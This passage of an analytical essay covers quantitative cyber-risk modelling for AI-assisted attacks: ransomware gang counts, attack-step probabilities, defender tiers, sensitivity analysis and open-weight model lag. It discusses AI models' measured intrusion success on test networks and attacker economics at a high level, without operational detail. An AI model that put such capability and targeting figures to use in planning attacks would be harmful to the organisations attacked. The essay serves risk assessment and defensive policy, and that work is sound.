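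For one of the nine attacks, nine human experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates separately, discuss them, and then estimate again. Each expert gave 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, which was too slow to repeat for every attack. The researchers therefore also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a network defender and a malware analyst. Each run of the simulation draws all its values from one expert, which keeps a pessimist's high figures together.

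### Ransomware against a smaller company

The attack that the human experts also assessed is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 staff and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a known flaw in a public-facing application, steals data, encrypts files, and demands payment to unlock the files and keep the stolen data private.

To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues started with roughly 700 affiliates, who pay a ransomware developer a share of their proceeds to use its software. They assumed that about 200 of these were organised groups of ten, that 40% of those groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs. They estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts a year.

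The next table shows the most likely values without AI and the simulated experts' values for two levels of AI. The last column is for a model that can solve the hardest tasks the researchers selected from both benchmarks.

| Estimate | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Gaining initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
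| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Four other steps already had success rates of 85% or 90%, so the researchers didn't ask how AI would change them. Multiplying all nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance of success without AI. A success costs the victim about $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000 (30% of victims pay, and the mean payment is $550,000). With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the yearly loss is:

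10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

To add AI, the researchers had to convert benchmark results into the hardest task a model could solve. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from an OpenAI model that had solved five of 47 tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 for difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would bring the total to 120, so the method treats the model as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. The model had actually solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three harder ones.

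With that level of AI, the simulated experts' most likely total was $103 million, with a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves the hardest tasks, it was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The small gap between the $103 million and the original $102 million doesn't measure AI's effect, because the first figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average, and the second comes from multiplying most likely values. Murray and colleagues compared averages and found that AI increased the loss. The human experts expected a far larger increase than the simulated ones did, in places more than ten times as large.

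### What the nine models assume about defence

Some of the models specify a level of defence, using either RAND's security levels or the US Department of Energy's maturity levels, which run from 1 (basic) to 3.

| Attack | Target | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by phishing | Small firms, regional banks | None stated |
| Data theft with bought passwords | Clinics, law firms, schools and similar | None stated |
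| Phishing to steal and resell logins | Firms with 50 to 250 staff | Fixed: maturity 1, partly 2 |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet firms | None stated |
| Ransomware, smaller company | Firms with 75 to 250 staff | Fixed: maturity 1, partly 2 |
| Ransomware, large company | Revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Fixed: maturity 2, partly 3 |
| Sabotage, smaller utility | Electricity supplier with about 500,000 customers | Fixed: RAND Level 3 or just below |
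| Sabotage, large utility | Electricity supplier with 7 to 9 million customers | Fixed: between RAND Levels 3 and 4 |
| Espionage | Large aerospace and weapons contractor | None stated |

Murray and colleagues considered treating defence as a separate dimension but decided that it follows from the choice of target. They paired the two ransomware models and the two sabotage models to see whether AI would help attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims. In the ransomware models, AI attracted more gangs to smaller companies but hardly any more to large ones. The two groups of companies differ in size and in the ransom sought as well as in defence, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of better defences.

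An estimate for a fixed defender level can also combine several tiers. The smaller company in the ransomware model "generally implements the cybersecurity fundamentals well", which seems to match the baseline tier. But the estimate for gaining administrator rights cites a survey in which only 34% of medium-sized companies used multi-factor login. Most of those companies would be unmanaged under the four-tier scheme, so the 70% success rate for that step is an average over an unspecified mix of defenders.

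The researchers acknowledge that they left out how defenders might respond to AI-assisted attacks, because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster. They say the models could easily include such responses later.

### Where a tier success rate would enter

A tier success rate would replace part of the chain of probabilities, and how much depends on where the test starts and stops. If a test starts inside the network and ends when the agent controls the administrator accounts, its success rate would replace three probabilities that the experts estimated (running code, gaining administrator rights and moving between machines) and two that the researchers fixed (exploring the network and keeping a connection to it). Without AI, these five steps have a combined success rate of 17.4%.

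The other four probabilities multiply to 0.367. With 2,000 attempts a year and $0.8 million per success, the formula becomes:

expected loss per year = $588 million × success rate from inside

A rate of 17.4% gives the original $102 million. The next table instead uses invented rates for model B and the earlier invented mix for bigger organisations. Losses are rounded to the nearest $10 million.

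| Defender tier | Share of attempts | B's success rate from inside | Loss if every target were in this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | 20% | 0.85 | $500 million |
| Baseline | 40% | 0.70 | $410 million |
| Hardened | 30% | 0.60 | $350 million |
| Actively defended | 10% | 0.15 | $90 million |
| This mix | 100% | 0.645 | $380 million |

The same AI model would roughly quadruple the original loss if the victims were baseline companies, and slightly reduce it if they were all actively defended. A fuller version would also vary initial access and damage by tier.

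The simulated experts, five versions of Claude, all agreed that AI couldn't overcome network segmentation, however capable it was. Test results could already correct that view, because GPT-6.2 Astra won every run on Zero Energy, which was segmented. The router fault helped, so the results don't settle the question, but they are better evidence than the experts' agreement.

Murray and colleagues considered basing their estimates on one typical network, but rejected the idea because one network can't represent a whole class of targets and because data on specific networks is scarce. Testing several networks in each tier would address the first objection, but at considerable cost.

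Even a test that continued until the files were encrypted would replace only five of the ten estimates the human experts made. They would still have to estimate the number of gangs, the number of attempts, the chance that a victim pays, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. Intrusion tests can't remove the largest disagreements, because the experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of gangs than about the probability of each step.

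A test also measures what an AI agent does alone, whereas the published models describe a gang that uses AI. A gang member could step in when the agent got stuck, so the gang might succeed more often than the agent would alone.

### Multiplying the steps

The researchers say that multiplying the nine probabilities is valid without assuming the steps are independent, because they ask for the probability of each step given that the previous one has succeeded. They also argue that the benchmark score accounts for some of the connection between steps, because a capable AI model helps with all of them.

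The benchmark score does not measure the defender's strength, though, and weak defences also make success at one step correlate with success at the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all companies are weak and an attacker passes each of four steps there 90% of the time. The other half are strong, and the attacker passes each step 30% of the time. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying that average across four steps gives a success rate of 13%. The true rate is the average of 0.9^4 and 0.3^4, or 33%. It is higher because most attackers who pass the first step are in weak companies, so their chance of passing the second is 75%, not 60%.

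The ransomware model may overstate how often attackers face detection software in the later steps of an attack. Its estimates for running code, exploring the network and moving between machines all cite a figure that about half of companies have software for detecting attacks across their systems. Companies where an attacker has already run malicious code are less likely to have this software, so the last two estimates should assume a lower share. Testing the whole attack separately in each defender tier avoids much of this problem because it doesn't average weak and strong companies together.

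### Simulated experts and old benchmarks

Claude supplied all the estimates of AI's effect for eight of the nine attacks, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. On the ransomware attack that people also assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

Some of Claude's answers make little sense. In the ransomware table, better AI slightly lowers the chance of running malicious code. For espionage and for ransomware against large companies, the models predict less harm with late-2025 AI than with no AI. Claude's stated reason was that AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues add that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowers the average even if AI has no effect.

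The researchers describe the simulated experts as experimental and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The researchers also point out that simulated experts are much faster and cheaper than people, so they only have to match people to be useful. Human experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task on a benchmark.

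The benchmarks may now be a bigger problem. The researchers chose Cybench and BountyBench partly because the best AI models scored only about 55% and 12.5% on them, respectively. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra both solve every task, the nine risk models would produce the same expected losses for both, even though the two had opposite results on Zero Energy.

Murray and colleagues defend benchmarks by arguing that experts can estimate the harm from an AI model that doesn't exist yet if they know which tasks it would solve. This is an advantage over intrusion tests, but benchmarks lose it once new models can solve the hardest task.

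### Checking the estimates against incidents

The researchers checked the ransomware model against total ransom payments. Under the model, each gang collects about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member. The researchers assume that roughly 3,000 people work as ransomware affiliates. If each earned about $210,000, the total would be around $600 million. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

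This is a fairly weak check because it relies on the researchers' own guess at the number of affiliates. It also covers only ransoms, while recovery costs make up 80% of the estimated damage. And it tests only the figures without AI, so it can't show whether the experts were right about how much AI adds.

The number of victims is harder to check because the comparison depends on how many people were in a typical affiliate. The model implies that a gang of ten carries out about 13 successful attacks a year. The ransomware group LockBit had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims over four years, or roughly three victims per affiliate each year. If a typical LockBit affiliate was a gang of ten, the model predicts about four times too many successful attacks. If it was one person, ten affiliates would have had about 30 victims a year, and the model predicts fewer than half that many.

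Murray and colleagues argue that numerical forecasts are useful partly because they can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and losses hardly change, the researchers know to revise it. Incident investigators could make this check more informative by recording each victim's tier. Counts by tier would reveal if the model predicted too many victims in one tier and too few in another, errors that might cancel out in the total.

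## How far the estimate depends on the assumed mix of defenders

Counting real victims by tier would take years. Until then, an analyst can change the assumptions behind an estimate and see which matter. In the invented country, where 60% of organisations are unmanaged, 30% baseline, 9% hardened and 1% actively defended, model B's expected loss is $3.59 billion a year. Nobody knows a real country's shares that precisely, and the British breaches survey can't separate baseline organisations from hardened ones.

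### Changing one share at a time

The simplest check is to move a few percentage points from one tier to another and leave every other input unchanged. The shares must add up to 100%, so an analyst who raises one must say which other share falls.

The effect of moving organisations between tiers depends on the expected loss per organisation in each tier. With the invented figures, that loss is $280 a year for an unmanaged organisation, $1,000 for a baseline one, $12,500 for a hardened one and $200,000 for an actively defended one.

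| Change to the invented mix | Successful intrusions per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,625 | $3.59 billion |
| 10 points from unmanaged to baseline | 12,225 (−3%) | $3.67 billion (+2%) |
| 10 points from unmanaged to hardened | 12,475 (−1%) | $4.82 billion (+34%) |
| 1 point from baseline to hardened | 12,650 (+0.2%) | $3.71 billion (+3%) |
| 1 point from hardened to actively defended | 12,600 (−0.2%) | $5.47 billion (+52%) |

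Misplacing 1% of the country's defenders at the top of the scale raises the estimated loss by half, whereas misplacing 10% at the bottom barely changes it.

These rows show the effect of counting errors, not the effect of organisations improving their defences. An organisation that improves its defences is still attacked as often and still loses as much per successful attack, so if 10,000 hardened manufacturers hired security teams, the country's loss would fall by $100 million, or about 3%.

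Changing one input at a time also misses the combined effect of errors in two inputs. Suppose the actively defended share is 2% instead of 1%, and B's success rate against those organisations is 0.31 instead of 0.05. The first error alone adds $1.9 billion to the estimate, and the second alone adds $10.3 billion. Together they add $22.6 billion, nearly twice the sum of the separate effects, because twice as many organisations face the higher rate. *Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (2016) gives this as the reason for global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the inputs at once.

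### Bounds without a full distribution

Often the evidence supports only a range for each tier's share of organisations. Suppose the analyst is confident that 40–70% of organisations are unmanaged, 20–40% baseline, 5–20% hardened and 0–5% actively defended, but can't say which values within those ranges are more likely. What share of organisations could B break into if it attacked each one once?

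This is a linear programme, a problem with a weighted sum to maximise or minimise and limits on each quantity. With x₁ to x₄ as the four shares, the analyst maximises and then minimises

0.70x₁ + 0.50x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.05x₄

subject to

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1
- 0.40 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.70
- 0.20 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.40
- 0.05 ≤ x₃ ≤ 0.20
- 0 ≤ x₄ ≤ 0.05

A spreadsheet can solve this, but it is also easy by hand. Setting every share to its minimum accounts for 65% of the organisations and leaves 35 percentage points to assign. For the maximum estimate, these go to the tiers where B succeeds most often: 30 to the unmanaged tier, which is then full, and 5 to the baseline tier. For the minimum estimate, they go to the tiers where B succeeds least often: 5 to the actively defended tier, 15 to the hardened tier and 15 to the baseline tier.

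maximum: (0.70 × 0.70) + (0.25 × 0.50) + (0.05 × 0.25) + (0 × 0.05) = 0.628

minimum: (0.40 × 0.70) + (0.35 × 0.50) + (0.20 × 0.25) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.508

So B would break into 51% to 63% of organisations, a useful estimate given how little the analyst knew about the mix of defenders.

The estimated loss varies much more with the assumed mix than the number of successful intrusions does. Under the same limits, successful intrusions stay between 11,975 and 13,050 a year, but replacing the success rates with the expected losses per organisation gives a total loss of anywhere from $1.07 billion to $13.0 billion a year. The mix in which B breaks into the fewest organisations has the highest loss because it has the most banks.

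Because two models face the same mix of defenders, the analyst should also bound the difference between them, which can show which one breaks into more organisations even when their separate results overlap. Over the same ranges, the invented model A would break into 56% to 76% of organisations, which overlaps with B's result. But for every mix within those ranges, A breaks into more organisations than B, by 5 to 13 percentage points, and B has the higher expected loss. Neither result holds for every possible mix. In the earlier invented mix for bigger organisations (20%, 40%, 30% and 10%), which lies outside these ranges, B breaks into 42% and A into 41%.

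### Dividing the uncertainty among the inputs

An extreme mix counts as much as a likely one in the bounds. To estimate the probability of a $10 billion loss, the analyst needs a probability distribution for every input, including the mix.

The Dirichlet distribution is the usual choice for shares that must add up to 1. It has one parameter per tier, here 60, 30, 9 and 1. Each tier's average share is its parameter divided by the total, and a larger total means less uncertainty. These parameters are roughly equivalent to sorting a random sample of 100 organisations into the tiers and finding 60, 30, 9 and 1 in each. They give 90% ranges of 52–68% for the unmanaged share and 0.05–3% for the actively defended share.

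Suppose the other inputs keep the same averages but are uncertain. Each success rate is as uncertain as it would be after about ten runs. Attack frequencies are uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and losses per success by a factor of three. These distributions are all invented.

Sobol indices then divide the variance of the total loss among the inputs. To calculate one for the mix, a computer

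1. draws a mix from the Dirichlet distribution and holds it fixed
2. draws thousands of values for everything else and averages the resulting losses
3. repeats this for many mixes and takes the variance of the averages
4. divides by the total variance of the loss.

The result is the first-order index, the share of the variance that the analyst could expect to remove by learning only the true mix. The total index, which includes interactions, is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew everything except the mix.

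| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Defender mix | 10% | 53% |
| Success rates | 19% | 68% |
| Exposure | 3% | 19% |
| Loss per success | 8% | 41% |

The first-order indices add up to 40%. The other 60% comes from combinations, such as more banks than expected combined with a higher success rate against them. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each combination counts towards every input involved in it.

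The table treats the four shares as a single input because they depend on each other. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) warns that ordinary Sobol indices can be misinterpreted when inputs are dependent. Its simplest remedy is to put dependent inputs together, so that the groups are independent of one another, and calculate the indices for each group. If a better model also attracts more attacks, success rates and exposure depend on each other too and should go into one group. Another option is the Shapley effect, which divides the effect of each combination of inputs among those inputs so that the percentages add up to 100. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) shows that the Shapley effect belongs to a broad family of indices that work with dependent inputs.

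That paper also allows measures other than variance, which helps here. The standard deviation of B's loss is $6.2 billion, well above the average of $3.59 billion, so a few disastrous draws produce most of the variance. An analyst might prefer to ask which input most affects the chance of a loss above $10 billion.

The percentages also depend on how much uncertainty the analyst assigns to the inputs. If the sample had been 1,000 organisations with the same proportions, the indices for the mix would drop to 2% and 10%, and the total variance would fall by almost half. A published table of indices therefore needs to include the input distributions.

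### The mix at which a decision changes

A decision-maker may only need to know whether the loss is above some level. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would stop a quarter of B's successful intrusions in every tier. It pays for itself if the expected loss is above $4 billion. At $3.59 billion it saves about $0.9 billion, so the government turns it down.

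Each extra point moved from hardened to actively defended adds $1.875 billion, so the break-even is

(4.000 − 3.593) / 1.875 = 0.22 points

If 1.22% of organisations are actively defended instead of 1%, the government should buy the safeguard. A survey is unlikely to distinguish these shares. In a simple random sample of 2,112 organisations, the number of businesses in the British breaches survey, a share of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points either way. The evidence about the mix is therefore too imprecise to settle the decision.

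Other decisions depend much less on the assumed mix, such as which of the two models to restrict if the government can restrict only one and wants to prevent the larger loss. B would cause a smaller loss than A only if the country had almost no actively defended organisations and fewer than about one hardened organisation for every 94 unmanaged ones. The invented mix has about 14. An error that large is very unlikely in any country with banks, because banks are usually well defended, so disagreement about the mix is no reason to delay this decision.

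Break-even analysis is the method I expect most readers to find useful, because they only have to judge which side of the break-even point the true mix of defenders falls on.

### When nobody has tested active defenders

The 0.05 success rate used so far for B against active defenders is invented. In a real table, that row would probably be marked "untested". According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI said in May that its evidence didn't show how AI would perform against defended enterprise systems. The Zero Energy result has since covered hardened systems, but not defenders who respond to an attack.

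Without a test, the rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and B's expected loss anything from $1.6 billion to $41.6 billion. The next table uses 95% exact intervals to show how much a series of failed runs would reduce the upper limit.

| Runs, all failed | Highest rate still compatible | Expected loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | $41.6 billion |
| 10 | 0.31 | $13.9 billion |
| 30 | 0.12 | $6.2 billion |
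| 72 | 0.05 | $3.6 billion |

Ten failures in a row are still consistent with a loss almost four times the original estimate. An analyst who knew the hardened rate was 0.25, and assumed that B does no better against active defenders than against hardened ones, could set a lower maximum for the loss ($11.6 billion) without running any tests.

The $13.9 billion figure is an upper limit on the loss consistent with the test results, so it shouldn't be the main estimate. If every success rate was equally likely before the test, the average success rate after ten failures is 1 in 12, or about 8%, and the expected loss is $4.9 billion.

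The number of victims hardly depends on the success rate against active defenders. Raising that rate from 0 to 0.31 increases B's successful intrusions from 12,525 to 13,142 a year, or about 5%, because active defenders face only 2,000 attacks a year, compared with 12,000 for unmanaged organisations. A helpline for victims could decide how many staff to hire without knowing the rate, but an insurer couldn't set a price.

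B's loss is higher than A's for any believable mix of defenders, but this assumes that A never beats active defenders, and nobody has run a test that could confirm that. If A's zero came from ten failed runs, its true success rate against them could also be as high as 0.31, and A's loss would exceed B's at any rate above 0.066.

### Choosing the next test

Murray and colleagues argue that a risk model can show evaluators where further tests would have the greatest impact. In the invented example, the Sobol calculation shows fairly clearly that this is the tier with active defenders. Learning B's exact success rate in that tier would remove about 18% of the variance in the loss, while learning its rates in the other three tiers would remove less than 1% combined.

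If the goal is instead to estimate the number of victims, the unmanaged tier matters most. It accounts for about 70% of the variance that success rates contribute, while the actively defended tier accounts for less than 1%. Evaluators therefore have to decide what they are estimating before they choose which network to build.

A test can also be worthless even if it reduces uncertainty. For example, no result in the unmanaged tier could change the decision about the safeguard that pays for itself above an expected loss of $4 billion. Even if B broke into every unmanaged organisation it attacked, the expected loss would rise only to $3.67 billion.

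A test against active defenders could change the government's decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 75% chance that B's true rate against them is 0.02 and a 25% chance that it is 0.14. The average is still 0.05, so without a test the government rejects the safeguard. If a perfect test revealed a rate of 0.14, the expected loss would be $7.2 billion, and the safeguard would save $1.8 billion for its $1 billion cost. The test would therefore give the government a 25% chance of gaining $0.8 billion a year, so it should be willing to pay up to about $200 million for a year's use of the result. A real test would leave some doubt and be worth less, but a few weeks' wages for a security team still look cheap compared with $200 million.

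The best next step may be a survey rather than more attacks on copies of organisations' networks. Sorting organisations into tiers costs less, and the mix of defenders had the second-highest total index. The most useful survey would focus on the top tiers, for instance by contacting every bank, hospital and power company instead of more small shops.

### Defenders and attackers change

All of these methods hold the world still while the analyst varies the numbers. The real figures move, sometimes in opposite directions.

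Some defenders will get stronger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the NCSC has already encouraged organisations to use AI-enhanced defences. A hardened company moves up a tier if such tools let it respond to alarms at night without hiring anyone.

When some organisations improve their defences, attackers may go elsewhere. Suppose half of the invented country's 90,000 hardened organisations become actively defended, and attackers redirect all 2,250 attacks on them to unmanaged organisations. Those attacks previously produced about 560 successes and $560 million of losses, but now produce 1,575 successes and $32 million of losses. The country's total number of victims rises by 8% while its total loss falls by 15%. Someone who counted only victims would conclude that the better defences had backfired. Although errors in the assumed mix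 of defenders have little effect on the victim count, it changes when attackers choose different targets.

Success rates within a tier can change even if no organisation does anything different. In May 2025, NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* warned that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The baseline tier allows 14 days for critical updates. If the time attackers need to exploit a new flaw falls from ten days to one, an organisation that updates on the last permitted day is exposed for 13 days instead of four. A survey would still put that organisation in the baseline tier, but a success rate measured on a fully updated test network would be too low for it.

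Faster patching has the opposite effect. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, and his best guess is that work to patch the internet has accelerated. Each disclosure eventually helps organisations that install the fix, but in the meantime it helps attackers target those that haven't. Lambert also cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders are under strain, which he reads as a sign that the system is working. However, if overstretched teams take longer to answer alarms, success rates rise in the tier that accounts for more than half of B's expected loss.

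### How far behind are open models?

Nobody can enforce safeguards on an open-weight model. The time it takes open-weight models to match a closed model therefore affects how soon a test of the closed model with safeguards switched off reflects what ordinary criminals can do.

AISI's July 2026 analysis estimates the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. On longer attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the comparison on longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than short tasks to test on.

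Other measurements agree fairly well. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports a UK–US study in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. A difference in scores doesn't translate directly into months. When the best models are improving quickly, a model half a year behind can score far below them.

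Open models may also raise exposure by making attacks cheaper. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the invented criminal who makes $2,000 from each hardened organisation he breaks into, an $85 run breaks even at a success rate of about 4%, and a $1.19 run at about 0.06%. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the range than the other three models, but at its price one successful break-in would cover the cost of more than a thousand failed runs.

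AISI warns that its lag figure of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict whether future open models will repeat the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An analyst should therefore treat the figure as a planning assumption and keep checking it.

### How long to trust a published estimate

Forecasts of AI's cyber abilities have quickly become outdated. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Neither rate converts directly into a tier success rate, but an analyst who had planned around the November figure would have needed new tests within three months.

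Between April and December 2026, the strongest tier that any model had beaten in AISI's published tests moved from unmanaged to hardened.

Some parts of an estimate go out of date faster than others. A result for a named model, scaffold and network remains an accurate record of that test, but a claim about the best available model can become outdated with the next release. The defender mix probably changes slowly enough for a yearly survey. In December, the NCSC advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date, as reported by Help Net Security, which suggests that surveys should be no more than a year apart.

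Four months is a sensible default interval for recalculating the combined estimate. It is the short end of AISI's range for the open-model lag and slightly less than AISI's February doubling time, but the choice is still a judgement. The analyst should recalculate sooner if a model succeeds in a tier where every earlier model failed, or if an open model matches the model used in the estimate.

A conclusion close to its break-even point goes out of date sooner. The government's decision to turn down the safeguard would reverse if B's success rate against active defenders rose from 5% to just over 6%, an increase that a slightly better scaffold might produce in a week.
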